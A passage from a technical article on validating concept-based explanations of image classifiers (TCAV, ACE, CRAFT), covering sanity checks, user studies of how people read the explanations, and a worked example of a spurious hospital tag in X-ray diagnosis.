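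TCAV scores from two layers therefore measure somewhat different things and can contradict each other. Nicolson and colleagues built Elements, a dataset of simple shapes with controlled colours and textures, so that they knew what each class depended on. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the CAVs recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" near the output but none in earlier layers.

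To see how common this is, they computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

$$S = \left| 2\,(q - 0.5) \right|,$$

where $q$ is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random concepts. If all the layers agree, $S$ is 1, and if they split evenly, it is 0. With three layers out of four on the same side, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases scored 0.5 or less.

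A user should report the results for every layer tested and draw no conclusion if they conflict, since picking only the layer with the clearest result would hide the conflict. Matching results are weaker evidence than they seem, because every layer is tested with the same concept pictures. If every striped object in those pictures is a T-shirt, the results for all the layers may reflect T-shirts rather than stripes.

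### Look for entangled concepts

Two concepts are entangled when the CAV for one also responds to the other. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. Colours and shapes were independent in the first, only triangles could be red in the second, and red and triangle always appeared together in the third. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" CAVs rose with each version. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

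Nicolson and colleagues then tested the class "striped triangles". With the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores at several layers. With the second, "red" scored high too. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they concluded that it probably didn't use colour and that the score for "red" was misleading.

That conclusion is uncertain. In the second version, anything red and striped must be a striped triangle, so even a network with perfect accuracy could use red as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Showing the network red striped squares, which it never saw in training, would help to test this. If it called them striped triangles, the high score for "red" would be correct.

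In practice, a user can check a CAV by making CAVs for related concepts and tabulating their cosine similarities. Some will normally differ from zero. For example, the "red" CAV pointed partly away from "blue" and "green" because a shape can have only one colour. When two concepts overlap more than their meanings suggest, the user needs pictures that show one without the other, like Stock and Cisse's paired photographs.

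### Check for dependence on position

Kim and colleagues flatten a layer's activations into a single list, so the CAV has separate weights for each position in the picture. If the stripes in the concept images are always on the left, the CAV may stand for "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by undoing the flattening. At each position $(i, j)$ they compute the length of the CAV's weights across the layer's $c$ channels, which are the measurements it makes there:

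$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{c} v_{ijk}^2}.$$

For a layer with 8 × 8 positions, this gives a map of 64 numbers. An even map means no position dominates, and a near-zero region contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. The maps were even when the concept could appear anywhere and lopsided when the researchers restricted it to one side. They averaged the maps over many CAVs because the map from a single CAV can be uneven by chance.

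If the map is lopsided by mistake, the user can add mirrored copies of the concept pictures. The user may also want to test position itself. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random concepts. CRAFT avoids confusing a concept with its position by averaging over positions.

### A plausible result that failed the checks

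Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a ResNet50 they had trained to detect melanoma in photographs of skin. They tested 12 medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and three features that shouldn't matter: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. For each concept, they used 70 pictures and trained 30 CAVs, each with different contrasting pictures.

The irregular versions of the medical signs had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. But with random skin pictures for contrast, the medical CAVs classified held-out pictures with only 50–65% accuracy, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the researchers instead used pictures in which experts had marked the sign as absent. CAVs for the three irrelevant features reached 80–90%.

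The better contrasting pictures caused another problem. They made the CAV for regular blood vessels more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two have opposite medical meanings. This had not happened with random contrasting pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

The overlap is unsurprising. The pictures of regular and irregular vessels both showed visible vessels and the contrasting pictures showed none, so both CAVs should contain something like "vessels present". A relative CAV for irregular against regular vessels would be a better test of irregularity. The low accuracy is a more serious problem, and it could not be seen from the scores.

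The TCAV score for the ruler was above the random average at one layer and below it at another. The CAVs at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one over the other. The researchers left the question open.

### Is the classifier's normal the right direction?

Even with good pictures, the arrow at right angles to the classifier's boundary may not point towards the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain that the classifier's task is to separate two folders, and doing this well often means cancelling out other things that vary in the pictures.

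Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. A plaster on the skin raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the plaster's direction is (1, 0). A brighter photograph raises both numbers equally. A classifier that uses only the first number will make mistakes, because brightness changes it too. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and perfectly separates photographs with plasters from those without, so training gives the classifier the weights (1, −1). This direction is 45 degrees away from the plaster's. If the class logit has the gradient (1, 2) for every image, a plaster raises the logit by 1, but the sensitivity along the classifier's direction is $(1 - 2)/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.7$. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when it should be 1.

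Pahde and colleagues recommend a "pattern" CAV:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)},$$

where $t$ marks whether a picture shows the concept. With only two folders, this points in the same direction as the difference between the average activations, the method that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for its stability. In the example, brightness averages out over many pictures and leaves (1, 0).

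They tested this on networks using images in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a skin photograph. For each image, they took the change in activation when the concept appeared as the true direction. The pattern CAV was closer to this direction than the normal of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets. This test favours the pattern CAV, which estimates an average of these changes. The test is still fair, because a TCAV user wants to know what happens when the concept appears.

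The support vector machine detected the concept more accurately. High accuracy on held-out pictures therefore doesn't show that the normal vector points in the right direction.

A second experiment used computer-generated birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or the wings, so every network had to rely on that part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV scores were from 0.5. The pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance on all three networks, while the classifier normals fell short of it on two. However, this measure ignores the sign of the difference, so a score of 0 counts as much as a score of 1. On the third network, a ResNet18, every method reached the maximum, perhaps only because TCAV scores tend to be close to 0 or 1 so near the output.

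More convincing evidence comes from using the CAVs to repair networks. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to an unwanted concept, which should work only if the CAV points in the right direction. According to a saliency method, 62% of the evidence for a prediction in the VGG16 originally came from the region with the timestamp. Retraining with classifier normals reduced this to between 54% and 60%, while retraining with the pattern CAV reduced it to 26%. For the two other networks, the differences were only a few percentage points.

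These results can be consistent with Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that the method of computing a CAV hardly changes its direction, because many classifiers include a penalty that keeps the weights small. As this penalty grows, the normal from ridge regression approaches the difference between the averages. The simplest check is to compute both directions from the same activations. If they give different TCAV scores, the difference between the averages is the better choice.

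### Run ACE and CRAFT again

ACE and CRAFT need a different kind of check, because the user doesn't know in advance which concepts should appear. The basic test of stability is to repeat the run with a new random seed, then with another sample of images, and then with more or fewer concepts. Repeating it with the same seed isn't enough, because a fixed seed makes even unstable output repeatable.

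Software can compare two runs by pairing their concepts so that the total cosine similarity between the paired directions is as high as possible. CRAFT's directions contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated ones look similar by this measure. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A value of 0.8 between two "chain saw" runs may therefore mean very little without a baseline, which the user can get by also pairing the chain saw concepts with those of an unrelated class. Similarities between ACE's cluster centres are inflated in the same way at any layer without negative activations.

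Changing the number of concepts will change the list even if nothing is wrong. A "wheel" concept in a run with 10 concepts may become "tyre" and "hubcap" in a run with 30. A person has to look at the pictures to tell such a split from a concept that has really disappeared.

Checking whether a particular conclusion recurs across runs is often more useful than checking whether the whole list of concepts matches. A developer who suspects that "basketball" depends on jerseys can run ACE ten times and count how often a jersey cluster appears among the top five concepts. If it appears all ten times, that would rule out a lucky draw of segments or starting points, but the concept might still include skin, because every run would use the same photographs.

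### Remove the concept

Removing a concept tests whether the network's answer depends on it. CRAFT's deletion curves do this for a ranked list of concepts. For a single CAV of length 1, the simplest method is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot v)\,v.$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the CAV for "road" is (0.8, 0.6). The amount of road is 3, and removing it leaves (0.6, −0.8). If the CAV for "wheel" is (1, 0), this also reduces the amount of wheel from 3 to 0.6, so a changed prediction could be due to either concept. The user could try to keep the amount of wheel at 3, but the only activation with no road and 3 units of wheel is (3, −4). That is further from the original, and a layer that ends in a ReLU could never produce it. The network's output for such an activation may reveal little about how it processes real pictures.

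*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, from May 2026, extends removal to combinations of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the software erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. The researchers took their concept directions from the text side of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, so they didn't have to collect concept pictures. They tried three ways of erasing a concept, including one that holds the other concepts fixed, as in the example.

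For trucks that a ResNet18 misclassified, erasing a single concept often changed the prediction. The most widely applicable concept was "taxi" with one method (55% of the images), "van" with another (65%) and "civic", presumably the car model, with the third (75%). All three suggest that the network treated the trucks as smaller road vehicles. A user who had tried only one method might have put too much weight on the exact word.

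The researchers also split the images of each kind of prediction into two random halves and compared the most frequent explanations. In most cases the halves largely agreed. But a repeatable explanation can still have the wrong label. For satellite images of farmland, erasing the direction labelled "memorial" changed a VGG19's prediction in 90% of cases. The direction therefore mattered to the prediction, but its label was surely wrong. The error probably comes from the translation between the network's activations and CLIP's, which worked worst for VGG19.

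To avoid testing every combination, the software also assumes, when computing abductive explanations, that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. When the researchers tested this assumption with random concepts, it held in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the network and the type of prediction. They proved that the contrastive explanations don't need it, so those are safer to rely on.

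In their last experiment, the researchers used an image generator to remove the concepts from the pictures themselves, for example by replacing the sea and the freight around a ship with white. The networks still classified 96% of the edited images correctly, and their activations still contained the removed concepts. The researchers suggest that the networks infer the sea from the rest of the picture. The "sea" direction may also partly stand for "ship", which would be another case of entanglement. Either way, a network can depend on its internal "sea" direction even when the picture shows no water.

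Changing the picture is usually more relevant to a developer than changing the activation, because users will supply pictures. For the arthritis X-rays, covering the hospital tag and running the network again is a quick, direct test. Erasing the concept from the activation is more useful when the concept is hard to edit out of the picture, as a texture is. Both tests need a control. When covering part of the picture, the developer should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere, and when erasing a concept from the activation, they should also remove an equal amount of a random direction. Pfau and colleagues' RCAV adds the concept instead of erasing it.

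### A checklist

| Check | Fault it can reveal | What software can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a second folder of concept pictures | The result depends on one set of pictures | Compare the CAVs and scores | Whether the pictures show the concept and resemble the training data |
| Test the CAV on held-out pictures | The CAV barely represents the concept | All of it | Whether to find more pictures or drop the concept |
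| Test several layers | The result holds at only one layer | All of it | What to conclude when layers disagree |
| Compare CAVs of related concepts | The score belongs partly to another concept | Compute the similarities | Which overlaps make sense, and which new pictures would separate the concepts |
| Map the CAV's weights by position | The CAV stands for the concept in one place | Draw the map and mirror the pictures | Whether position should matter |
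| Compute the difference between averages | The classifier's normal points the wrong way | All of it | Little, unless the scores differ |
| Repeat ACE or CRAFT | The concepts come from one lucky run | Repeat the runs and match the concepts | Whether matched groups show the same thing |
| Remove the concept, with a control | The network doesn't need the concept | Erase it from the activations | Whether the label is right and an edited picture is realistic |

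## Reading the output, and how well people do it

An explanation can pass all of these checks and still mislead someone who infers too much from it. The table lists four typical outputs, each with a tempting misreading and an interpretation that the calculation supports.

| Output | Tempting but wrong | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV gives "striped" a score of 0.9 for the class "zebra" | Stripes make up 90% of the network's decision | For 90% of the zebra images, a tiny step in the CAV's direction would raise the zebra score |
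| CRAFT gives a concept a total Sobol index of 0.6 for "wolf" | The concept provides 60% of the evidence for "wolf" | When CRAFT varies the amounts of all its concepts at random, 60% of the variation in the wolf score involves this one |
| ACE ranks a group of segments first for "wolf", and a user names it "snow" | The network recognises wolves by the snow | These segments have similar activations, and the direction they define raises the wolf score for most wolf images |
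| TCAV gives "sea" a high score for "ship" | The sea in a photograph makes the network answer "ship" | A direction learned from pictures of the sea raises the ship score, but it may also stand for things that often appear with the sea |

### What the scores leave out

A TCAV score is a share of images, so the scores of different concepts don't have to add up to 1. For the class "zebra", "striped" could score 0.9, "hooves" 0.85 and "grass" 0.8. The score also ignores the size of a concept's effect, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a concept is 1.5 times as important as one that scores 0.6. Even specialists describe the score loosely. Ghorbani and colleagues introduce it as an approximation of a concept's "average positive effect" on a prediction, and then correctly define it as a share of images.

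Low scores are just as easy to misread. A TCAV score of 0.1 means that a step towards the concept fails to raise the class score for nine images out of ten, usually because it lowers the class score. Readers may instead take it to mean that the concept hardly matters, but a concept with no consistent influence would more often score somewhere in the middle. Someone who wants to know why a network misses zebras should therefore look at the bottom of the list as well as the top.

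A Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score. Suppose CRAFT finds a snow concept for both "wolf" and "husky", each with a high index. Snow may raise the wolf score and lower the husky score, but a reader who takes a high index as evidence for the class will conclude that the network treats snow as a sign of both animals.

Users can also make mistakes by giving a group of patches a misleading name. For example, a group that the user called "snow" might also contain patches of white fur. Relying on the name, the user might collect photographs of wolves without snow and retrain the network. But if the network responds to any pale, soft surface, it will still mistake a white husky on a lawn for a wolf. Testing it on photographs of white dogs on grass and dark dogs on snow would help to show whether it responds to snow specifically.

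A name that fits in one class may also be wrong in another. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied individual features, the numbers from which a network computes its class scores. In one network, a single feature helped to explain predictions in 534 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it is unlikely to stand for the same visible thing in all of them.

Whether a concept causes a prediction depends partly on whether "concept" means the CAV or the thing the CAV is named after. TCAV computes the CAV's effect on the class score from the network's own calculations, so that effect is more than a correlation. The link between the CAV and its name is a correlation, however, so a "sea" CAV can partly represent ships. Geng and colleagues similarly object that neither TCAV nor ACE checks which part of an image activates the feature behind a prediction. Their own method blurs part of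 the image and accepts that part as the source only if the feature switches off.

They also show that a common feature isn't necessarily important. For each image, they added up the features' contributions to the class score, largest first, until the total reproduced the network's answer. In one class, a feature was active in 93.0% of the images but was included in that total in only 9.3%. A user who notices snow in nearly every wolf photograph therefore can't conclude that the network relies on snow to recognize wolves.

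A concept that causes the network's prediction may only be correlated with the condition being predicted. The hospital tag on the knee X-rays can cause the network to diagnose arthritis, but it doesn't cause the disease.

### Spotting the odd one out

Most early tests with people measured whether they could see that the pictures in a group belong together, which is a simpler task than interpreting a score. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images, five from one concept and one intruder. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for 15 of ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for 15 concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

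In a second test, 30 people chose between four segments from one ACE concept and four random segments from the same class. They picked the ACE concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They were then asked to describe it in one word. On average, only 56% used the most common word or a synonym, though the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

People thus agreed much more on which pictures belonged together than on what to call them. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but only "person" would lead someone to expect the concept in a photograph of someone's back.

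Zhang and colleagues made the task slightly harder. They highlighted one concept in an image and asked people to choose the matching group from five groups of the same class, then to name each group in one or two words. The concepts from NMF were easier to interpret than those from clustering or PCA. Their clustering worked on whole images instead of segments, so it only approximates ACE. Elisha and colleagues used much the same design with 58 people, and also asked them which groups they could recognise at all.

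The name a person gives a feature is hard to mark as right or wrong. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a test that partly avoids this problem. Participants study examples of a feature, then click where they expect to find it in a new image. Someone who has misunderstood the feature will tend to click in the wrong place, whatever name they have in mind.

None of these tests required knowledge of the network. Participants could have found every intruder in ACE's groups without knowing that the groups were related to a classifier.

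### Do machine-learning experts see more?

Fel and colleagues gave an intruder test to 36 machine-learning experts and 37 people with no particular knowledge of computer vision. Each question showed five crops, including an intruder from another concept of the same class. This makes the task hard, because most crops from "chain saw" photographs look as if they belong together. The result isn't comparable with ACE's 99%, because the two tests used different images and questions.

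| | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, original concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.81% | 67.03% |
| Preferred the sub-concept for a given crop | 76.1% | 74.95% |

The percentages are consistent with each person answering 15 questions of each kind. If so, experts found an average of 10.5 intruders among the original concepts, and lay people found 9.2. The gap suggests that some experience helps, even in a task that seems to require only good eyesight. Experts have probably seen more ImageNet photographs, and they may know that networks often group images by texture. They may also have tried harder, since everyone was an unpaid volunteer and the experts had more reason to care.

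The gap is weak evidence about xAI expertise. The experts' field was machine learning, which usually includes model engineering but may not include experience with explanation methods. The questions also didn't cover what a concept revealed about the network, so they didn't test for the kinds of mistake in the table at the start of this section.

Experts still missed three in ten intruders among the original concepts. Matching the experts would have removed only about a quarter of lay people's errors. Lay people did better with sub-concepts, which are better grouped, and closed about two-thirds of the gap to the experts' score on the original concepts.

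With sub-concepts, lay people's scores rose by 6.0 percentage points (p = 0.043) and experts' by 4.6 (p = 0.18). Only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that only they benefit, because a study of 73 people can't establish so small a difference between the groups.

### Predicting the network's answers

Recognising a group is of little use unless it helps people to understand what the network does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, proposed a direct test. Each participant studies five images together with the network's answers and an explanation of each answer. They then predict the network's answers for seven new images, without seeing any explanations. This happens three times. Other participants do the same without explanations, and the utility score compares the two groups:

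$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}.$$

A score of 1 means the explanations didn't help, and a score below 1 means people did better without them. The test images come without explanations, so people have to rely on a rule they have learned and can't read the answer off the heatmap.

Colin and colleagues tested six saliency methods on 1,150 online workers in three situations:

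- **Husky or wolf.** The network relies on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the images shown are ones it gets wrong, so recognising the animal doesn't help.
- **Leaves.** The network separates two plant families whose leaves have no telltale difference in shape. People have to notice details such as the veins or the edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** An ImageNet network often confuses these two classes. Again, half of the answers shown are wrong.

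Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on ACE and CRAFT. They also tested CRAFT without the heatmaps that locate its concepts in each image, which is a fairer comparison with ACE. Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method, was the best of the six methods on huskies and wolves.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
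| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On huskies and wolves, people who had trained with CRAFT predicted the network's answer 94.5% of the time on average, compared with 82.5% for Grad-CAM, 71.0% for ACE and 61.6% for no explanation. This is the best evidence that people can use CRAFT's output without expert training. Workers in this benchmark typically spent five to eight minutes on the whole task, which is hardly long enough to learn the mathematics behind the method, such as Sobol indices. But they only had to read the output, and a concept like snow is easy to recognise. The researchers had already chosen the layer, run the method and designed the display.

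For the leaves, the scores were much closer together. Two of the other saliency methods scored 1.13, so CRAFT's 1.15 is barely a lead.

For the foxes, people did worse with every concept explanation than with no explanation. Those who had trained with ACE were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Colin and colleagues had suggested that saliency maps fail here because both foxes have ears and fur in the same places, and people need to know what about the ears matters. CRAFT's example crops didn't help either, though they should supply this information. People who see a crop of one fox's ear beside a crop of the other's may still not know what about the ears matters.

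Researchers usually compare saliency methods by deletion, removing pixels instead of concepts. Colin and colleagues also found that saliency methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. They didn't test concept methods in this way, but the good deletion results for CRAFT's ranking still don't show that people will understand it.

A utility score also depends on how well people do without explanations. The accuracies without explanations are identical in the two papers, so Fel and colleagues evidently reused the earlier group's results. Geng and colleagues repeated the test with 465 people, including a new group without explanations. On huskies and wolves, people who had trained with ACE were right 68.7% of the time, slightly below the earlier 71.0%. But accuracy without explanations was 68.2%, up from 61.6%, so ACE's score fell from 1.15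 to 1.01. On otters and beavers, a new pair of classes, ACE scored 0.96.

ACE's original advantage was therefore probably due in large part to a weak comparison group, but CRAFT's advantage was too large to explain this way. Dividing CRAFT's original accuracy by the new group's accuracy would still give a score of about 1.39, if the images were equally difficult. Geng and colleagues' method did better than both ACE and CRAFT on all three of their tasks, and significantly better on two, which suggests that explanations could be improved even for untrained readers.

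### Finding a hidden bias

The husky network has one obvious fault, whereas *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) gave people a network that relied on several features at once. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also correlated with which animal it was, while its posture and the background were not. By changing one attribute at a time, they confirmed that the network's score depended mainly on the legs, then on colour and, more weakly, on block shape.

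They randomly assigned 240 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The first group saw five concepts, each illustrated by images with the relevant regions highlighted. The concepts came from a version of ICE, adapted because this network's activations included negative values. The second group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the network's score. The third group saw counterfactuals, altered versions of an image that show what would change the network's answer. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

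| Attribute | Relevant to the network? | Correct with image grid | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | Yes | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | Yes | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. More than four in five people in the concept group thought the background mattered, and about two in three thought the colour didn't. People shown the counterfactuals averaged 84.5%, which was not significantly better than those shown the grid.

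These participants had more preparation than most. They all held an academic degree and watched three tutorial videos, including one on how to use their explanation. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice, or whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding or were obvious copies. That left 59 of the 80 in the concept group and 71 of the 80 in the grid group, so the results come from the people who understood the instructions best.

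Their written answers show where the reasoning went wrong. Many expected the explanation to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One person argued that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and the ends of the spine, but it highlighted at least the whole animal in every image. The argument is reasonable, but the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks and the position of its legs all occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted region can't show which of them matters.

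The concepts also contained little information. Sixt and colleagues showed the five that correlated most strongly with the network's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. An xAI specialist might have noticed that the question couldn't be answered from the display, but probably couldn't have answered it either. CRAFT might have found better concepts and would have ranked them by importance, but its heatmaps would have had the same problem with overlapping features.

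Some people made a different mistake with all three kinds of explanation, reasoning that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in blue. Most of those who expected a strict rule missed the colour bias, while people who thought in terms of "more likely to be blue" did better. A short lesson on probability might well have helped.

### How many concepts people can handle

ACE starts with 25 clusters per class, and CRAFT's users typically ask for 10 to 25 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people can use lists of that length. They recruited 125 online workers, most of whom had little background in machine learning, and gave each ten photographs of scenes. One group saw only example images for each class. The others had to tick the concepts they could see in each photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The software added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each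 of four possible classes.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Agreement with the network's answer | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers calculated the agreement figures for the concept lists by taking the class with the highest score given the concepts each person had ticked, rather than using people's own guesses. They chose only photographs for which a perfect set of ticks would lead to the network's answer, so every failure in the concept groups came from a concept that someone overlooked or ticked by mistake. The figures exclude the errors that a real explanation would add.

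Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, though the evidence for a limit is mixed. People overlooked more concepts as the list grew, but their agreement with the network hardly changed. Their preferences were clearer, with 82% choosing explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% wanting 64. Time may be the best argument for a short list, because people took four times as long with 32 concepts as with example images and did only slightly better.

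These explanations were weighted sums of labelled concepts, so the study didn't test TCAV, ACE or CRAFT. Users of ACE and CRAFT must also work out what each concept is before they can look for it. The researchers expected machine-learning expertise to make no difference to the ticking task, because it only involves recognising things in pictures. The intruder test with CRAFT gives some reason to doubt that, because experts were better at finding the odd crop, which also only required looking.

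### Letting people change the concepts

Readers can't test their interpretation of a printed list. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people with varying knowledge of machine learning and birds mock explanations for a bird classifier. The concept explanation was a bar chart, partly modelled on TCAV's, that showed how much each part of the bird mattered. A line through a part's name meant that the part wasn't visible in the picture.

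The fixed version of this chart confused 16 of the 24 people. In another version, people could edit the bird, for example its wing colour, and watch the chart and the prediction change. Six people used this to correct their understanding of the fixed chart. One said it had helped explain what the crossed-out names meant, which a line of text under the chart could also have done.

The version that let people edit the bird had two options for each of six parts, which made 64 different birds possible, and 12 of the 24 people found it overwhelming. Most learned to change one part at a time and then change it back, as an experimenter would. People preferred a simpler feature that showed the name or location of a part when they moved the mouse over it. The study didn't use a real explanation method, and its main results are ratings and interviews, so it can't show how much interaction improves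 accuracy.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied how people make decisions with a model's help. They used concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a list of concepts chosen by people and then calculate an answer from that list. Users can correct a concept with a slider and see whether the answer changes. ACE and CRAFT instead look for concepts inside a network that was not built around predefined ones.

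In one experiment, 12 dermatology doctors and trainees judged ten pictures of skin conditions. The model was right on 70% of them, and the participants, working with it, were right on 78.3%. Nobody did the task without the model, so it is unclear whether it helped. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 adjustments in total, but only 14 of these changed the model's answer. Correcting a sign such as "plaque" or "scale" often didn't change the diagnosis, because the model weighted the signs differently from the doctors.

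When participants didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, more often than the model was right. When they did use them, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped people judge how far to trust the model. It is at least as plausible that people used the sliders because they already doubted the answer.

In the second experiment, 104 lay people, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts behind the advice raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which is weak evidence in a study with so many comparisons. Letting people change the concepts produced no significant gain. Seeing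 the concepts also made people agree more often with both models, so an explanation can make people more willing to follow a model without making them much better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Bad readers or bad explanations?

Training would probably prevent several of these mistakes. A few minutes' instruction should stop someone from reading a TCAV score of 0.9 as 90% of a decision, or a high Sobol index as support for a class. The crossed-out bird parts needed only a clearer label. People who expect every image to follow the rule could learn that a network may use a clue that is only sometimes right. Anyone can form the habit of writing down two possible names for a group and looking for a picture that fits only one.

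Other failures came from the explanation itself. Training would not help people separate an animal's colour from the shape of its blocks when the display highlights the same area for both. The fox results suggest a similar limit. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when a model combining concept scores with learned weights classified an image correctly, the concept it ranked as most important was in the picture only about 55% of the time. The ranking might still describe the network correctly, because a network may respond to its internal "sea" direction when there is no sea. But anyone who reads it as a description of the picture will be wrong almost half the time, however much they know about xAI.

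An expert can refuse to draw a conclusion in such cases, a useful skill that these studies barely measured. Sixt and colleagues' participants had to answer "relevant" or "irrelevant" and could not say that the concepts were inconclusive. The utility benchmark also requires an answer for every image. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't account for users' expertise in machine learning, and that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

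Errors in recognising what is in a picture are hard to assign to either category. People given a list of 32 concepts overlooked about 43% of those present. They hadn't misunderstood anything, so a course on TCAV wouldn't have helped them spot more, but a shorter list or a display that pointed to each concept in the image might have.

None of these studies asked people to interpret a TCAV score, so they don't show how common the 90% mistake is. The closest evidence is the confusion over the bird chart, though that was partly about the crossed-out names.

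Few of the participants were working developers. Most were online workers, students or academics, and the 12 doctors and trainees were experts on skin. CRAFT's 36 machine-learning experts were the closest to developers, but their task was to pick the odd one out of five image crops. None of these studies followed a developer trying to explain a fault in their own network, who could rerun the method, edit the images and retrain. Such a developer could catch many of the mistakes described here, but would also have a favourite theory about the fault and more reason to see it confirmed.

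## Using the methods in model development

A team building an image classifier collects and labels pictures, trains a network, studies the errors, and repairs the data or the network. It then releases the result or repeats the cycle. TCAV, ACE and CRAFT need a trained network, so the team uses them to study errors, and their results usually lead the team to return to its data.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides this part of the work into four tasks: diagnosing where the errors are, identifying a concept that might explain them, validating the link, and mitigating it. It also distinguishes whether a network associates a concept with a class from whether that association causes the errors. For example, a network may associate a hospital's tag with arthritis even though blurred X-rays cause most of its errors.

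### Following a hospital tag from suspicion to repair

The arthritis network can serve as an example for all four tasks. The hospitals and figures here are invented.

Suppose the team has 4,000 training X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A is a specialist clinic that prints a tag in the corner of its X-rays, and 800 of its 1,000 knees are arthritic. Hospital B prints no tag, and 600 of its 3,000 knees are arthritic. The tag therefore helps predict arthritis, and a network may learn to use it.

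The test set has 1,000 X-rays in the same proportions. The network wrongly reports arthritis in 10 of the 50 healthy knees from hospital A (20%) and in 18 of the 600 from hospital B (3%). The overall false alarm rate is 4.3%, which looks unremarkable. The engineer sees the problem only after splitting the errors by hospital, which is possible only if the team recorded the hospital when collecting the data.

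The tag is one possible cause. Other possibilities are that Hospital A's machine produces a different contrast, or that the healthy patients at a specialist clinic have knees that look worse than average. A radiologist can check the last one by looking at the ten false alarms.

If nobody had thought of the tag, the engineer could run CRAFT on the X-rays that the network labels "arthritis" and look for a group of crops that show printed letters. ACE would probably find the tag too, because about 29 in a sample of 50 arthritic X-rays would carry it, just enough for the cluster to remain after ACE's clean-up.

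Once the engineer suspects that the model relies on the tag, they can test this with TCAV. It is better to fill the concept folder with X-rays from hospital B that have the tag pasted on, and the comparison folder with other X-rays from hospital B. If the tagged X-rays came from hospital A instead, the CAV would mix the tag with everything else that differs between the hospitals.

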